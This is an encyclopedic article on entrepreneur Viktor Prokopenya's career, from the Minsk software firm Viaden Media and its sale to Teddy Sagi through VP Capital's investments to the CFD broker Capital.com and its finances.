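# Viktor Prokopenya: a career from Viaden Media to VP Capital and Capital.com

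## Who is Viktor Prokopenya, and how did he build and sell Viaden Media?

Viktor Prokopenya is a Belarusian and British technology entrepreneur and investor, born in Minsk on 21 July 1983. At eighteen he started the software company Viaden Media. About ten years later he sold it to Teddy Sagi, the Israeli billionaire who founded the gambling software company Playtech. Prokopenya set up his investment company, VP Capital, in 2012. His main business today is Capital.com, an online trading company founded in 2016. He lives in London, where he moved after the Belarusian authorities detained him in 2015 over business allegations that they dropped the following year.

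His name has two common spellings in English. "Viktor Prokopenya" follows the Russian form and "Viktar Prakapenia" the Belarusian one, which Belprauda's admiring online profile *Viktor Prokopenya* gives as his original name. Nasha Niva's *Belarusian Businessman Buys Australian Game Engine Developer for $45mln*, a Belarusian news story from 2012, uses another variant, "Viktar Prakapienia".

Prokopenya's mother was a mathematician. His father, who had a doctorate in physics and mathematics, worked at the Belarusian State University before going into business because science paid badly, according to Belprauda. His father died in a car crash when Viktor was sixteen, and Viktor began earning money for the family. Belprauda adds that at fifteen he had found a way to apply for freelance projects automatically, which helped him buy his father's firm from its co-owners at seventeen. The profile names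 no source for either story.

He continued to earn degrees while he ran companies. He took a bachelor's degree in information technology at the European Humanities University in 2004 and a qualification in software development at the Belarusian State University of Informatics and Radioelectronics in 2006. In 2010 he earned a law degree from the Belarusian State University and an MBA from Minsk's IPM Business School. Two American master's degrees followed, in internet marketing (Full Sail University, 2012) and finance (Northeastern University, 2016 or 2017), and in 2017 he completed a doctorate in business administration at SBS Swiss Business School. He also took an executive course in strategic marketing at Stanford in 2016. Belprauda's profile credits him with nine "leading universities", including Stanford, and two doctorates, but its own list of his degrees includes only one doctorate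 and none from Stanford. The profile also says his MBA came from Kozminski University in Warsaw. This is probably the same degree, because IPM taught its executive MBA under a Kozminski programme.

### Writing software to order

Viaden began as an outsourcing firm, like most Belarusian software companies of the time. In outsourcing, a foreign client describes the program it wants, engineers in Minsk write it, and the client pays for their work and usually owns the result. This suits a young company with good programmers and little capital, because it earns money from the first contract and doesn't have to find users itself. But its income grows only about as fast as its staff.

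Belarus encouraged the industry by creating the High Technologies Park (often "Hi-Tech Park" in English) in 2005, a special tax and legal regime for software companies. It is more a legal status than a place, since a resident company may have its offices outside the Park's territory, as the law firm Sorainen explains in a note to its clients. Membership was still modest when Viaden changed hands. Hi-Tech Park's *HTP Residents* (2012) put the total at 118 companies that November, and Sorainen counted 192 about five years later, when the government extended the regime to 2049. Aris (2025), in *Softswiss founder Ivan Montik builds global iGaming platform on Belarusian tech talent*, describes the Park of those years as a successful international hub that worked mainly on outsourcing. EPAM, the best-known Belarusian success, was also an outsourcing company, and it listed its shares in New York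 in February 2012.

Prokopenya later publicly criticized the model. Susloparov's *How did Viktor Prokopenya make his fortune?*, an article from about 2017, quotes him citing returns per employee of $1.86 million at Apple and $1.15 million at Google. The same passage gives a Belarusian figure of $33,000, which President Alexander Lukashenko had cited for one of Prokopenya's later companies and which was several times the national average. Prokopenya attributed the gap to the difference between selling services and selling original products. The comparison somewhat overstates his case, since Apple's headcount excludes the contractors' workers who assemble its phones. But the basic point holds, because a finished program can be sold to a thousand buyers for little more than the cost of selling it to one.

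### Gambling software

For its first five years, Viaden wrote web applications for American and European companies. Belprauda reports that its staff passed one hundred within two years of the start. In 2006 the company moved away from client work and began making its own products for what company histories call the online entertainment industry. It became a resident of the High Technologies Park in 2007.

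Much of this "entertainment" was gambling. Under the name Viaden Gaming, the company supplied software to online casinos. Suppliers provide the platform and the games, while operators run the sites and take the bets. Operators must follow the gambling law of every country where they have customers. As Aris notes, suppliers do not face the same rules, which makes their business simpler to run from Minsk. Viaden Gaming sold "white-label" software, a ready-made product that operators brand as their own. In early 2011 it obtained a software supplier certificate from the gambling regulator of Alderney, a Channel Island that licenses online casinos, and signed its first client there, according to InterGame's trade bulletin *iGaming News*.

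The move changed how Viaden made money, because an outsourcing client pays once for a piece of work, while a casino platform can earn for as long as people play on it. Aris describes how Softswiss, another company founded in Belarus, takes a percentage of its operators' revenue instead of charging them for the software. Viaden's terms may have differed. The order of the company's stages is fairly clear, but none of these accounts gives a revenue figure for any of them.

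Later accounts of Viaden tend to say little about its gambling business. Susloparov calls the company a developer of "game and software", and Belprauda describes it only as a "technology company". But the eventual buyer had made his fortune in casino software, and Viaden Gaming was probably a large part of what interested him.

### The iPhone and iPad apps

In 2009 the company opened a mobile division, Viaden Mobile, to write apps for the iPhone and later for Android. Yuri Gurski, who ran it, was an unusual choice because he came from publishing. He headed the Minsk office of the Russian publisher Piter until the end of 2009 and wrote some thirty popular computer books, including a bestseller on Photoshop.

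The division's great success was All-in Fitness, a 2010 app with more than 200 exercises explained through photos, video and audio, over 50 ready-made workouts, a pedometer and a database of 600,000 food products for counting calories. Hi-Tech Park's *Belarusians hit the Apple App Store Top again* (2010) reports that it reached first place in the App Store's Healthcare and Fitness category in more than 40 countries and the top 50 of all apps and games in 30, including the United States. The Park was publicising one of its own residents, but the App Store charts were public, and Apple itself recognised Viaden's fitness apps. Hi-Tech Park's *HTP Resident Viaden Media Won a Special Prize in App Store Rewind* (2011) reports that Apple's end-of-year selection of five apps per category included Viaden's calorie counter in 2011 and two of its other fitness apps in 2010.

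The same division also released casino games in the same months. In May 2010, iClarified's *Exploring the Other Side of the iPad* (2010), a promotional piece, presented a pack of nine slot machines at $6.99 and a poker app with fictitious bets. In October, iClarified's *New Must-Have App for Casino Lovers* (2010) announced a collection of ten casino games in much the same tone. The slot machines ran on Viaden's own random number generator, which decides which symbols come up. Three testing laboratories had certified it. Certification is a lot of effort for a $6.99 game, but real-money casinos need it, so the app business probably borrowed the technology from the gambling business.

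The two businesses also shared products. A press release on the site Nine Over Ten announces Viaden Mobile's Texas Hold'em Poker, an app for playing against other people online, and names Gurski as the company's chief executive. InterGame credits what looks like the same app to Viaden Gaming.

Viaden first sold to the public through its apps. The slot machine apps cost a few dollars per download, as was usual in 2010. Texas Hold'em Poker was free to download and had two in-game currencies, ordinary chips and "VIP gold chips". Free games of this type generally make money by selling such currency to their keenest players, though the press release does not include a price for the chips.

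The number of people who used these apps is harder to establish. Later profiles of Prokopenya credit Viaden with over 200 million installations by 2011 and call it the largest mobile developer in Eastern Europe. In July 2011, however, Hi-Tech Park's *HTP Resident-Company Viaden Media is the Awardee of the National Contest* (2011) put the users of Viaden's apps at 7 million people in 82 countries, and called the company "one of the biggest" mobile developers in the former Soviet states. One person may install several apps, or reinstall one after deleting it, but 200 million installations among 7 million users would still mean nearly thirty each. The larger number may include updates, or installations by everyone who had ever tried an app and dropped it. The 7 million is the safer figure for the size of the audience.

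Belprauda says Prokopenya was three times "Entrepreneur of the Year of Belarus", the contest in that headline. But in 2010, at least, the honour went to the company, as one of 32 awardees listed alongside 15 winners.

### Who founded it

The evidence strongly favours Prokopenya as the founder of Viaden Media, although some reference entries name Gurski. At least one of them names Gurski in its summary of key facts but credits Prokopenya in its main text. Gurski was eighteen in 2001, did not work in the software industry until 2006, and spent most of the decade in publishing. The Park's news items described him as head of the mobile department in 2010 and commercial director in 2011. Nasha Niva described Prokopenya as Viaden's former owner within about a year of the sale, and Aris names him as the founder. The confusion probably comes from Viaden Mobile, which Gurski co-founded in 2009, according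 to his biographies. He ran the division and was the public face of its apps, which were what most people knew of the company.

### The sale to Teddy Sagi

The better-supported account, given by both Aris and Susloparov, is that Playtech's founder, Sagi, bought Viaden himself, though some profiles name Playtech as the buyer. Playtech was listed in London and would normally have had to announce an acquisition of this size and the price it paid. As a private buyer, Sagi could keep the terms confidential, and neither he nor Prokopenya disclosed them.

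Only a few press estimates remain. Aris gives €95 million, the most common figure, and calls it "reported" without saying who reported it first. Susloparov gives a range of $70 million to $100 million, which he attributes to unnamed "financial experts" without giving their reasoning. Belprauda states €100 million as fact, without a source, and may have rounded up.

These figures are further apart than they look because they are in different currencies. At the exchange rate of late 2011, about $1.30 to the euro, €95 million was roughly $123 million, well above the top of Susloparov's range. One of the estimates must be wrong, unless somebody mixed up euros and dollars. The evidence supports only a rough price, between the high tens of millions and a little over a hundred million dollars. These accounts also don't give the size of Prokopenya's stake, so what he received would be unknown even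 if the price were certain.

The date of the sale is clearer. Aris places it at the end of 2011 and Belprauda also gives 2011, while some biographical entries on Viaden and Gurski give 2012. Susloparov writes only that Prokopenya joined the country's top earners in 2012, after the sale, which fits either year. Nasha Niva was already calling Prokopenya the "ex-owner" in the second half of 2012, so the sale had happened by then. Both dates would be right if the parties agreed the sale in the last weeks of 2011 and completed it in the new year, though no source describes the deal that way.

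Ivan Montik, the founder of Softswiss, remembers the sale as a turning point for his company. Softswiss was then writing software to order, and Montik told Aris that he began to wonder "why I'm doing the service when I can make my own products". He moved the company into casino software at the start of 2012, which also fits the earlier date for the deal. This is one man's recollection more than a decade later, but it suggests why people in Minsk paid attention to the sale. EPAM had already shown that outsourcing could build a very large company, while Viaden was an early example of a Belarusian firm that made its own products and found a foreign buyer for them.

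Sagi kept the development centre in Minsk and later split the company roughly into its two long-standing businesses. The fitness apps went to Sport.com, which also owned the websites sport.com and yoga.com, and the mobile and social games went to Skywind Group. Gurski became chief executive of Sport.com in 2013 and left in October 2014, when his contract ran out. He later co-founded Flo, the women's health app. Prokopenya did not stay with either business. Nasha Niva reported that by the second half of 2012 he had registered a technology investment fund on the Isle of Man and his next company, exp(capital), had opened an office in Minsk.

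## What did VP Capital invest in, and what became of it?

Prokopenya founded VP Capital in 2012 with money from the Viaden sale. It invests his own funds rather than those of outside clients, so he doesn't have to report returns to clients as an ordinary venture capital fund does. This makes it easier to find out how much he invested in his companies than how much he earned from them.

Prokopenya's biography on the Capital.com website says that he has invested through VP Capital since 2001, eleven years before the firm existed. Teaserclub's investor directory lists Viaden Media among the firm's past investments. The 2001 date probably comes from likewise counting his first company as a VP Capital investment.

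Susloparov reports that Prokopenya was Belarus's biggest taxpayer in 2016, with a bill of almost $1.5 million. At the country's flat income tax rate of 13%, that would mean an income of a little over $11 million, though Susloparov does not say how much came from each business.

### Currency trading, Minsk property and a bank

The core of VP Capital in its first five years was exp(capital), a market maker in foreign exchange. A market maker constantly quotes two prices, one at which it will buy a currency and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. If it buys a million euros at $1.1000 each and sells them at $1.1001, it earns $100. It can lose money if the price moves before it makes the second trade, so the business depends on fast software that keeps correcting the quotes.

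This work was very different from writing programs to order, and it drew some attention to exp(capital) in Minsk. According to Susloparov, the company was named Belarus's startup of the year in 2014 and its most successful IT company in 2016, and President Lukashenko visited in March 2017. The staff grew from 10 to 70. The company also made software for banks and brokers, and the British broker IG later bought its mobile app department.

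By 2014 Prokopenya also had a portfolio of street-level property in central Minsk, on Marksa, Myasnikova, Kisileva and Komsomolskaya streets. Soviet architects had put flats on the ground floors there, and he wanted to turn them into shops and cafés. He told Susloparov that a café at 8 Marksa Street had not yet paid off. Susloparov calls the firm one of the largest private owners of such property in the city, while some biographical entries call it the largest.

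It is unclear what happened to the buildings. In 2025 dev.by's *VP Capital Exits Belarus, Sells All Crypto Exchange Assets* reported that the firm had no business assets left in the country. (dev.by is a Belarusian technology news site in which VP Capital had invested.) Taken literally, that includes the buildings, but the article is about the crypto companies and gives no buyer or sale date for them.

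He also tried to buy the Ukrainian arm of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and was negotiating in July 2017. VP Capital looked at several other banks in Ukraine and Belarus that year. He dropped the Sberbank bid at the start of August and put off the other plans, citing poor market conditions.

### The $100 million plan

In December 2016, VP Capital announced that it would invest in computer vision, augmented reality and AI startups with Larnabel Ventures, the technology fund of Russia's Gutseriev family. Said Gutseriev, the son of the oil businessman Mikhail Gutseriev, ran the fund. Susloparov writes that they planned to invest at least $100 million. EU Reporter's *Viktor Prokopenya: The #AI revolution should be celebrated*, an interview from about a year later, counts ten companies that the partners had backed.

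The partners probably never spent the full $100 million. The sums that they or the press disclosed total about $47 million: $25 million for Capital.com, $10 million for the crypto exchange Currency.com, and up to $12 million for Banuba, which makes augmented reality software. They may have put more into companies for which they gave no figure. About three quarters of the disclosed money went into two trading companies that Prokopenya had founded himself, rather than into outside startups. The partners could still count Capital.com towards the plan because it advertised its use of AI.

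Much less is known about the others. Astro Digital, an American company that photographs the Earth from its own satellites, was the partnership's first investment, according to Euroradio's *Viktor Prokopenya Will Invest in the Next Big Thing*. Astro Digital launched two satellites in 2017, and Prokopenya wrote on Facebook that he expected daily images by the first quarter of 2018. Dronefence, a German company, detects unauthorised drones. EU Reporter calls it "Droneforce", presumably by mistake. Piper sells kits from which children build their own computers. None of these accounts gives the amount invested in any of these three companies.

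The partners had probably moved on from all three within a few years. In August 2021, VP Capital named Currency.com, Capital.com, Banuba and Facemetrics as active investments (VP Capital, 2021). The wording did not rule out others, but the firm would have had good reason to mention a stake in a satellite operator if it still held one.

### Banuba

Banuba, the AI startup closest to Prokopenya, grew out of exp(capital). Vadim Nekhai, a co-founder who ran its development office, dates the idea to spring 2016, when Apple, Facebook and Snapchat were taking up augmented reality. In Euroradio's *Viktor Prokopenya Invested $5 Million into Start-up*, he says that Banuba's key members had worked at exp(capital), the two companies had offices in the same building, and Banuba trained its software on exp(capital)'s computers. So when Larnabel Ventures and VP Capital (2017) announced a $5 million investment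 that February, Prokopenya was largely backing people he already knew as employees. Banuba was then based in Hong Kong, with a development subsidiary in Belarus and just over 30 engineers.

Augmented reality software adds computer-made images to a live camera picture, as face filters do. Nekhai divides the work into three steps. The program first finds a face and roughly where it is, then fits an outline to it, down to the pixel, and then follows it from frame to frame as it turns or changes expression. A filter that adds sunglasses needs all three steps to keep them in place when the wearer looks away. Nekhai says many companies could manage the first step but very few could manage the third.

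The hard part was doing this on a phone. Smooth video needs at least 30 frames a second, as explained in Banuba's *Viktor Prokopenya invests in AR SDK*, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. Phones also slow their processors after a few minutes of heavy use, to save the battery and avoid overheating. Nekhai told Euroradio that his team had found a way around this limit, but did not explain how. The engineers also wrote their own graphics code instead of using a ready-made game engine because, in Nekhai's words, "there is no room for mistakes".

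Banuba also worked on recognising age, gender and emotion from people's faces. Prokopenya suggested that a car could use the technology to notice a driver falling asleep, and Nekhai hoped that companies would one day judge their products by customers' expressions instead of by "likes". This part of the plan was more speculative. Nekhai admitted that Banuba could so far detect only some expressions, and it is much harder to establish the feeling behind an expression than to detect the expression.

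Prokopenya thought Banuba could make money mainly by licensing its software to other developers, or by giving the public free filters and charging brands to appear in them, for example in a video that turns a friend's head into a Starbucks cup. The company chose licensing. CEO Monthly's *Banuba Secures $7 Million Funding, Launches New SDK Bringing Augmented Reality (AR)* reports a second funding round of $7 million, from investors including VP Capital and Larnabel, which brought the total to $12 million. It also announces a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that other companies build into their apps. The kit could smooth skin, replace the background, animate an avatar and estimate the user's heart rate from small changes in skin colour. Prokopenya argued that the competing kits from Apple and Google worked mainly on expensive phones, while Banuba's worked on any iPhone or Android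 device.

In November 2022 dev.by reported that Banuba's senior managers had bought out its main investor. Accounts differ on who that investor was. Some biographical entries on Prokopenya say the shares belonged to Larnabel and that private investors bought some of them alongside the managers. But dev.by filed its story under the words "Banuba without VP", which points to VP Capital. The accounts could both be true if both partners sold, and VP Capital must have sold at some point, because it no longer claims any stake. Neither account gives a price, so it is unclear whether the investors made money on their $12 million.

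Banuba itself was still in business in August 2025, when it gave its headquarters as Dubai and its staff as 100. It also announced improvements to its video editor, its virtual backgrounds and TINT, a service that lets shoppers try on make-up on screen. The next month Agora (2025), an American company that supplies live video technology, presented a joint product with Banuba at a broadcasting trade fair. Banuba's *The world leader in Face AR* lists three co-founders in senior posts: Dmitry Ogievich as chief executive, Anton Liskevich in charge of products and Alexei Sokolskii in charge of research. The licensing plan thus worked well enough to support a mid-sized company, though face filters and backgrounds proved easier to sell than emotion reading.

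### What he said about AI

Prokopenya made his broadest case for AI in the EU Reporter interview, which appeared when he was 34, so between July 2017 and July 2018. The interviewer is admiring and does not challenge any of his claims. His published research is about traders. In "Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking" (2018), he and the economists Itzhak Ben-David and Justin Birru found that amateur currency traders raise their bets after a winning week, although past wins do not predict future ones.

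In the interview he compared AI to the internet and to electricity, and expected it to disrupt every industry. He thought that within a decade robots would be more common and new professions and forms of education would appear. He was broadly right that AI would spread far beyond technology companies, but his more specific claims have proved less accurate.

EU Reporter quotes Prokopenya as saying that AI needs little capital because "its main resources are big data and human talent". This was a fair description of Banuba, which built a working product with $12 million, but the developers of today's largest models spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres.

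He thought AI would take over mundane chores and free people for "more creative and interesting job roles". The argument depends on creative work being harder to automate than routine work, an assumption that has proved unreliable now that AI systems write, draw and compose. Banuba's own AI Clipping tool, as upgraded in 2025, picks the most engaging moments from a user's footage and cuts them to the beat of the music, which used to be a video editor's job. People whose chores are automated may still end up with better work, but he gave no reason why employers would offer it.

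The boldest claim was that eye control could make touchscreens obsolete. Banuba had applied for a patent on a method called Line of Sight, which finds the user's eyes in the camera picture and works out where on the screen they are looking. A cook with dirty hands could use it to turn the page of a recipe, or a musician could use it to turn the page of a score. The interview's description of the method is almost word for word what Nekhai had told Euroradio in February 2017, so it looks like company publicity rather than Prokopenya's own forecast.

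Nekhai was also more cautious. He planned no separate app for Line of Sight, and expected it to work better than hand control only "in particular moments". Euroradio's article says developers could not yet prevent all false responses, such as a phone treating a stray glance as a command. Banuba's blog likewise says that eye control did not always work accurately, and that Samsung had offered a version in 2013.

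The cautious view has held up better. Apple added eye tracking to the iPhone in 2024 as an accessibility setting, and the interview had also mentioned helping disabled people as a use. But phones still have touchscreens, and Banuba's 2025 announcement does not include an eye-control product. Prokopenya also told CEO Monthly that the world was in the middle of a change from smartphones to augmented reality glasses and lenses. Some people have since bought smart glasses, but most people still carry a phone.

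### Currency.com

Prokopenya and Said Gutseriev's other large project was the crypto exchange Currency.com. They launched it in 2019, after a 2017 decree that Prokopenya had promoted legalised such businesses in Belarus. They invested $10 million, split equally, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian tycoon cashes in on crypto* (2021). The exchange specialised in tokenised assets, digital tokens whose prices follow those of shares, commodities or stock indices. Customers could use bitcoin to bet on a company's share price without converting it to dollars or buying the share. Capital.com supplied the prices.

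Two years later, on 18 August 2021, VP Capital announced that it had bought all of Larnabel's shares in Currency.com and Capital.com and now owned both companies outright. The parties did not disclose the price. bne IntelliNews repeats an estimate by the Russian business daily *Vedomosti* that Said Gutseriev made $150 million from selling his crypto holdings that year. Those holdings included Gutseriev's own exchange, Zubr, in which Prokopenya had no part.

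The estimate is hard to reconcile with the same article's valuations of $500 million for Currency.com and $100 million for Capital.com. If Gutseriev still owned half of each company, his shares were worth about $300 million. Either he had a smaller stake by then, he sold at a large discount, or the valuations were too high. Even so, he probably did very well, because he had put only $17.5 million into the two companies.

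The sale came at a difficult time for the family. The European Union placed Mikhail Gutseriev under sanctions on 21 June 2021 over his support for Lukashenko, and Britain did the same on 9 August, nine days before VP Capital's announcement. But VP Capital says the applications to regulators in Cyprus, Britain and Gibraltar were made in the summer of 2020, before the sanctions. Neither side gave sanctions as a reason for the sale. A spokesman for Safmar Financial Investment, a company in which Said Gutseriev held shares, told *Vedomosti* that the projects had grown quickly and that the fund could sell at a sizeable premium. Crypto prices had reached a record that May.

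After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Prokopenya condemned the invasion and Currency.com stopped serving clients in Russia, reportedly the first trading platform to do so. A large denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests to knock it offline, reportedly followed.

VP Capital then sold the exchange in two parts. In 2022 it separated the Belarusian company, Dzengi Com, which it later sold to Innovative Business Company Holdings, an investor from the United Arab Emirates. Talks over the rest of Currency.com began in early 2023, dev.by reports. The buyer was CXNEST, which represented a group of investors that dev.by describes as based in Cyprus. The deal took 18 months because it needed approval from regulators in 28 American states and Gibraltar (Shome, 2025, *VP Capital Sells Crypto Platform Currency.com*). VP Capital announced its completion on 17 March 2025, again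 without disclosing the price.

In August 2021, VP Capital told bne IntelliNews that it planned to invest actively in crypto projects. But the announcement of the 2025 sale, reproduced in FX News Group's *Viktor Prokopenya offloads crypto business Currency.com to CXNEST*, states that the firm has "fully exited the crypto space". Without the price of either deal, outsiders cannot tell whether Prokopenya gained or lost by buying Larnabel's half of the exchange and selling all of it less than four years later.

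The sales also ended his business in Belarus. The authorities had already removed the local company, also called VP Capital, from the state register on 25 July 2024.

Capital.com is now the firm's only investment. *VP Capital Overview*, an entry in an investor directory, describes a strategy of concentrating "exclusively" on it. According to a copy of VP Capital's website hosted at another address, the firm holds no other companies and has "successfully exited" all its earlier investments in fintech, AI and machine learning. An exit is the sale of a stake, whether at a profit or a loss, and the firm has not published figures showing which of these sales were successful.

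## What is Capital.com, and how did it grow?

Capital.com is an online broker whose clients trade through its website or phone app. Its main product is the contract for difference (CFD), a bet with a broker on how an asset's price will change, made without owning the asset. If a client buys a CFD on gold and the price has risen when they close the bet, the broker pays them the difference, and if it has fallen, they pay the broker. Clients can also bet on a fall.

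CFDs usually come with leverage, which lets a client take a position larger than the money put down and multiplies both gains and losses. With $1,000 and leverage of 20 to 1, a client can take a $20,000 position in gold. If gold then falls by 2%, the client loses $400, or 40% of the stake. A 2% rise would earn $400, and a 5% fall would lose the whole $1,000.

### How the broker earns its money

In *How Capital makes money*, the company names the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, as its main source of revenue. exp(capital) also earned its money from the spread. In the company's own example, a £10,000 position in pounds against dollars costs $1.30 to open and close. The client pays this on the whole position but may have put down only a thirtieth of it, about £333, so each trade costs roughly 0.3% of the deposit, and ten trades a day would cost 3%.

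Capital.com also charges smaller fees. Clients generally pay a daily fee to hold a leveraged position overnight, and retail clients pay a 0.7% mark-up when the company converts currency for them. They can also buy a guaranteed stop-loss, an order that closes a position at exactly the price they chose, and they pay for it only if the market reaches that price.

A CFD broker can also profit from its clients' losses. When the client in the gold example loses $400, the broker gains $400. The broker can offset this by hedging, for instance by buying $20,000 of gold itself, and then it keeps only the charges. If it doesn't hedge, it keeps whatever the client loses but has to pay whatever the client wins. *How Capital makes money* covers neither client losses nor hedging. The group has had a dealing director responsible for its hedging strategies, so it does hedge, but it is unclear how much.

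### What regulators require

European regulators restricted CFDs in August 2018 because so many retail clients were losing money, and Britain adopted similar rules the next year. Leverage is limited to 30 to 1 for major currency pairs, 20 to 1 for gold and 5 to 1 for single shares. Brokers must close a client's positions when the money in the account falls to half the required deposit. In the gold example, this would happen after a 2.5% fall, unless the client had more money in the account. Retail clients cannot lose more than their account holds, and brokers must publish the share of retail accounts that lose money.

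There is decent evidence that leverage limits help traders. Heimer and Simsek (2017) found in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* that a 2010 US cap on leverage in retail currency trading cut high-leverage traders' losses by 40% and trading volume by 23%. Limits can also shrink the CFD business. Australia had 76% fewer CFD clients per quarter in the 2024 financial year than before it limited leverage in March 2021, according to figures from the Australian regulator reported by the trade news site Finance Magnates.

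Capital.com currently warns that 79.75% of retail accounts lose money trading CFDs with it. The warning appears on its international site above *Capital.com Appoints Mamoon Sbeih as Chief Strategy Officer* (2026), an August announcement. In November 2024, the company gave a figure of 82.67% in *Capital.com set to double technology team amid strong growth* (2024). The lower figure may not reflect an improvement, because the older one also covered spread bets, a similar product sold only in Britain, and the two may describe different companies in the group. About four in five is ordinary for the industry. Kimberley (2019), in *How Behavioral Analytics is Shaking Up the Retail Trading World*, puts the share of retail traders who lose money at around 80% as far back as the 1980s.

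Results also differ by region. Finance Magnates reported in September 2025 that, according to company data, 29% of British accounts had made a profit over the previous two years, compared with 15% in the Middle East and North Africa. The Middle East is Capital.com's largest market.

### From one app to a group of licensed companies

Capital.com was founded in 2016 and released its app in 2017 with the $25 million from VP Capital and Larnabel Ventures. It entered a market with established brokers such as IG and set itself apart mainly by advertising its use of AI.

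Brokers need a regulator's permission in most places where they look for clients, so Capital.com grew as a group of separately licensed companies. Its Cypriot licence, whose number dates from 2017, gives it access to the rest of the European Union. By November 2024 the group also had licensed companies in Britain, Australia, the Bahamas and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' approval came that March, according to the company's *Interim results for the period ended 30 June 2024* (2024). Client protection varies by licence; for example, the European limits on leverage do not cover accounts at the Bahamas company.

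The group obtained a Kenyan licence in 2025 and, in January 2026, a Cypriot licence for crypto services under the EU's new rules. Finance Magnates reported in late 2025 that it was also seeking licences in South Africa, Japan and Turkey and hiring chief executives for Brazil and Chile.

### Trading volume

The figure Capital.com publicises most is client trading volume, the total value of the positions its clients trade. It passed $1 trillion in 2023. The company reported $1.78 trillion for 2024 and $3.42 trillion for 2025 in *Capital.com Reports Strong 2025 Growth as Trading Volume Reaches $3.42 Trillion* (2026).

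Capital.com's trading volume continued to grow in 2026, though less evenly. It was $1.27 trillion in the first quarter, according to *Capital.com Issues Q1 2026 Trading Platform Update* (2026), and $1.13 trillion in the second, according to *Gold Accounts for 42% of Q2 Trading Volume* (2026). The total for the two quarters was about 60% higher than in the first half of 2025. The Middle East accounted for 57% of second-quarter volume and Europe for 22%.

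The company's counts of individual trades seem inconsistent. It reported that trades in the first quarter of 2026 were up 81% on a year earlier, and later put that quarter's total at 45.4 million. But its 2025 announcements imply about 48 million trades in the first quarter of 2025, which would mean that trades fell slightly. The company may have stopped counting the opening and closing of a position as two trades, which would roughly explain the difference.

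These volumes are very large because they include the borrowed part of each position and count the same money again whenever a client trades. The client with $1,000 adds $20,000 to the total by opening one gold position. Opening five a day for 200 days would add $20 million. Real clients trade similar amounts on average. Finance Magnates reported that 35,000 traders in the Middle East and North Africa produced 52% of volume in the first half of 2025, which works out at about $22 million each. A small number of very active traders probably raise that average a lot.

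The broker keeps only a small fraction of this trading volume as revenue. The spread in the pound-dollar example is about 0.01% of the position, so a trillion dollars of such positions would bring in around $100 million, before the costs of staff, advertising and technology. Revenue also depends on the spreads in different markets and on gains or losses from unhedged trades. The group reported a 35% rise in net revenue in the first half of 2024, when volume rose only 6% on the previous six months, but it did not say which period it was comparing the revenue with.

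### What the filed accounts show

The group's results announcement for that half-year gave revenue growth but not revenue itself. The British company, Capital Com (UK) Limited, has to file accounts, so its figures are more reliable, but they cover only part of the business.

| Year | Net trading revenue | Profit for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £15.4 million | £1.9 million |
| 2022 | £29.1 million | £4.1 million |
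| 2023 | £29.7 million | about £1.4 million |
| 2024 | £40.9 million | £4.45 million |
| 2025 | £18.8 million | £1.49 million |

The figures for the first two years come from FX News Group's *Capital.com UK posts 88% rise in 2022 Revenues to £29.1 million*. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Shome's (2025) *Capital.com UK’s 2024 Profit Jumps 215% Despite Higher Expenses*, and the 2023 profit is calculated from the 215% increase in that title.

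The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was. That year, the group moved many of the British company's employees to a new service company, reducing its average headcount from 116 to 30, and changed how it pays the British company (Chepkova, 2026, *Capital.com UK Revenue Halves as Group Moves Staff to Separate Entity*). Clients don't appear to have left in large numbers, since the money the company held for them rose from £19.7 million to £21.7 million. But the £1.49 million profit makes the year look slightly better than it was, because profit before tax was only about £522,000 and a tax credit probably supplied the rest.

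The UK company's revenue is mostly rebates from the rest of the group, so it doesn't show what British clients paid. In 2022 these rebates came from its parent company in Cyprus. The UK company is a "matched principal" broker, which means that it offsets each client's trade with an identical one and carries no market risk itself. Any profit or loss from taking the other side of British clients' trades would therefore appear elsewhere in the group.

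### Smart Feed

The AI feature in Capital.com's early advertising was Smart Feed, a stream of messages and lessons inside the app. In World Finance's *Capital.com's innovation*, Anastasia Akula, then chief operating officer, said the software monitored each client's trades for patterns that suggested a known bias, alerted the client and offered educational material about it. Prokopenya explained the reasoning in the same article: "Human beings are not specifically designed to trade on the financial markets."

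One of its main targets was the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners quickly and holding on to losers in the hope that they recover. This habit can ruin even a trader who is usually right. In *Under the Hood of Capital.com's Machine Learning Effort* (Golovtchenko, 2018), Ivan Gowan, then chief executive, gave the example of a trader who called the euro-dollar rate correctly 61% of the time. The trader's average loss was 83 pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent here) and the average gain was apparently 48, so the trader lost about three pips per trade overall.

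Gowan said the system could recognise more than 50 biases and that, since its introduction, more clients than ever were keeping their profits. He gave no figure for this and no comparison with similar clients who had not used the feature. He also had a model of what would have happened if clients had set a stop-loss, an order to close a position automatically at a chosen price. In the model, with a stop at 2% of their capital, 13.3% of clients would have had positions forcibly closed for lack of funds, compared with 51% in reality. A stop-loss prevents forced closures by taking the loss earlier, so the model does not show that these clients would have ended up with more money.

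Capital.com no longer seems to use the name Smart Feed. It released a rebuilt app in May 2026, and *Capital.com Rebuilds Its Trading App Around Slower Decisions* (Chmiel, 2026) lists an AI assistant among the app's three main additions. The assistant searches markets and answers questions but does not place orders. A separate screen shows clients their own past behaviour, which is fairly close to the original idea of Smart Feed. The company's plans for 2026 also include "AI-driven behavioural safeguards", so it still wants software with a similar purpose.

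### The study of winning traders

Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya (2018) found in *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking* that amateur currency traders bet more after a winning week. The first versions date from 2015 and 2016, when Prokopenya was still at exp(capital), so the traders in the paper were not users of Capital.com's app.

The researchers measured how each person's trading changed from one week to the next, and compared weeks that followed a gain with weeks that followed a loss. A trader who has just made a lot of money has more to bet with, so the researchers looked closely at results around zero. Someone who gained 0.1% last week is in nearly the same financial position as someone who lost 0.1%, so a sudden jump in trading at exactly zero suggests that people are reacting to having won.

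They found such a jump. The main tests in the appendix to the working paper (Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya, 2016) use up to 42,880 observations, each covering one trader in one week. The change in average trade size was about 12 to 15 percentage points higher after a winning week than after a losing week. For the number of trades, the gap was 60 to 70 points. They found no jump in either measure at half a standard deviation above or below zero.

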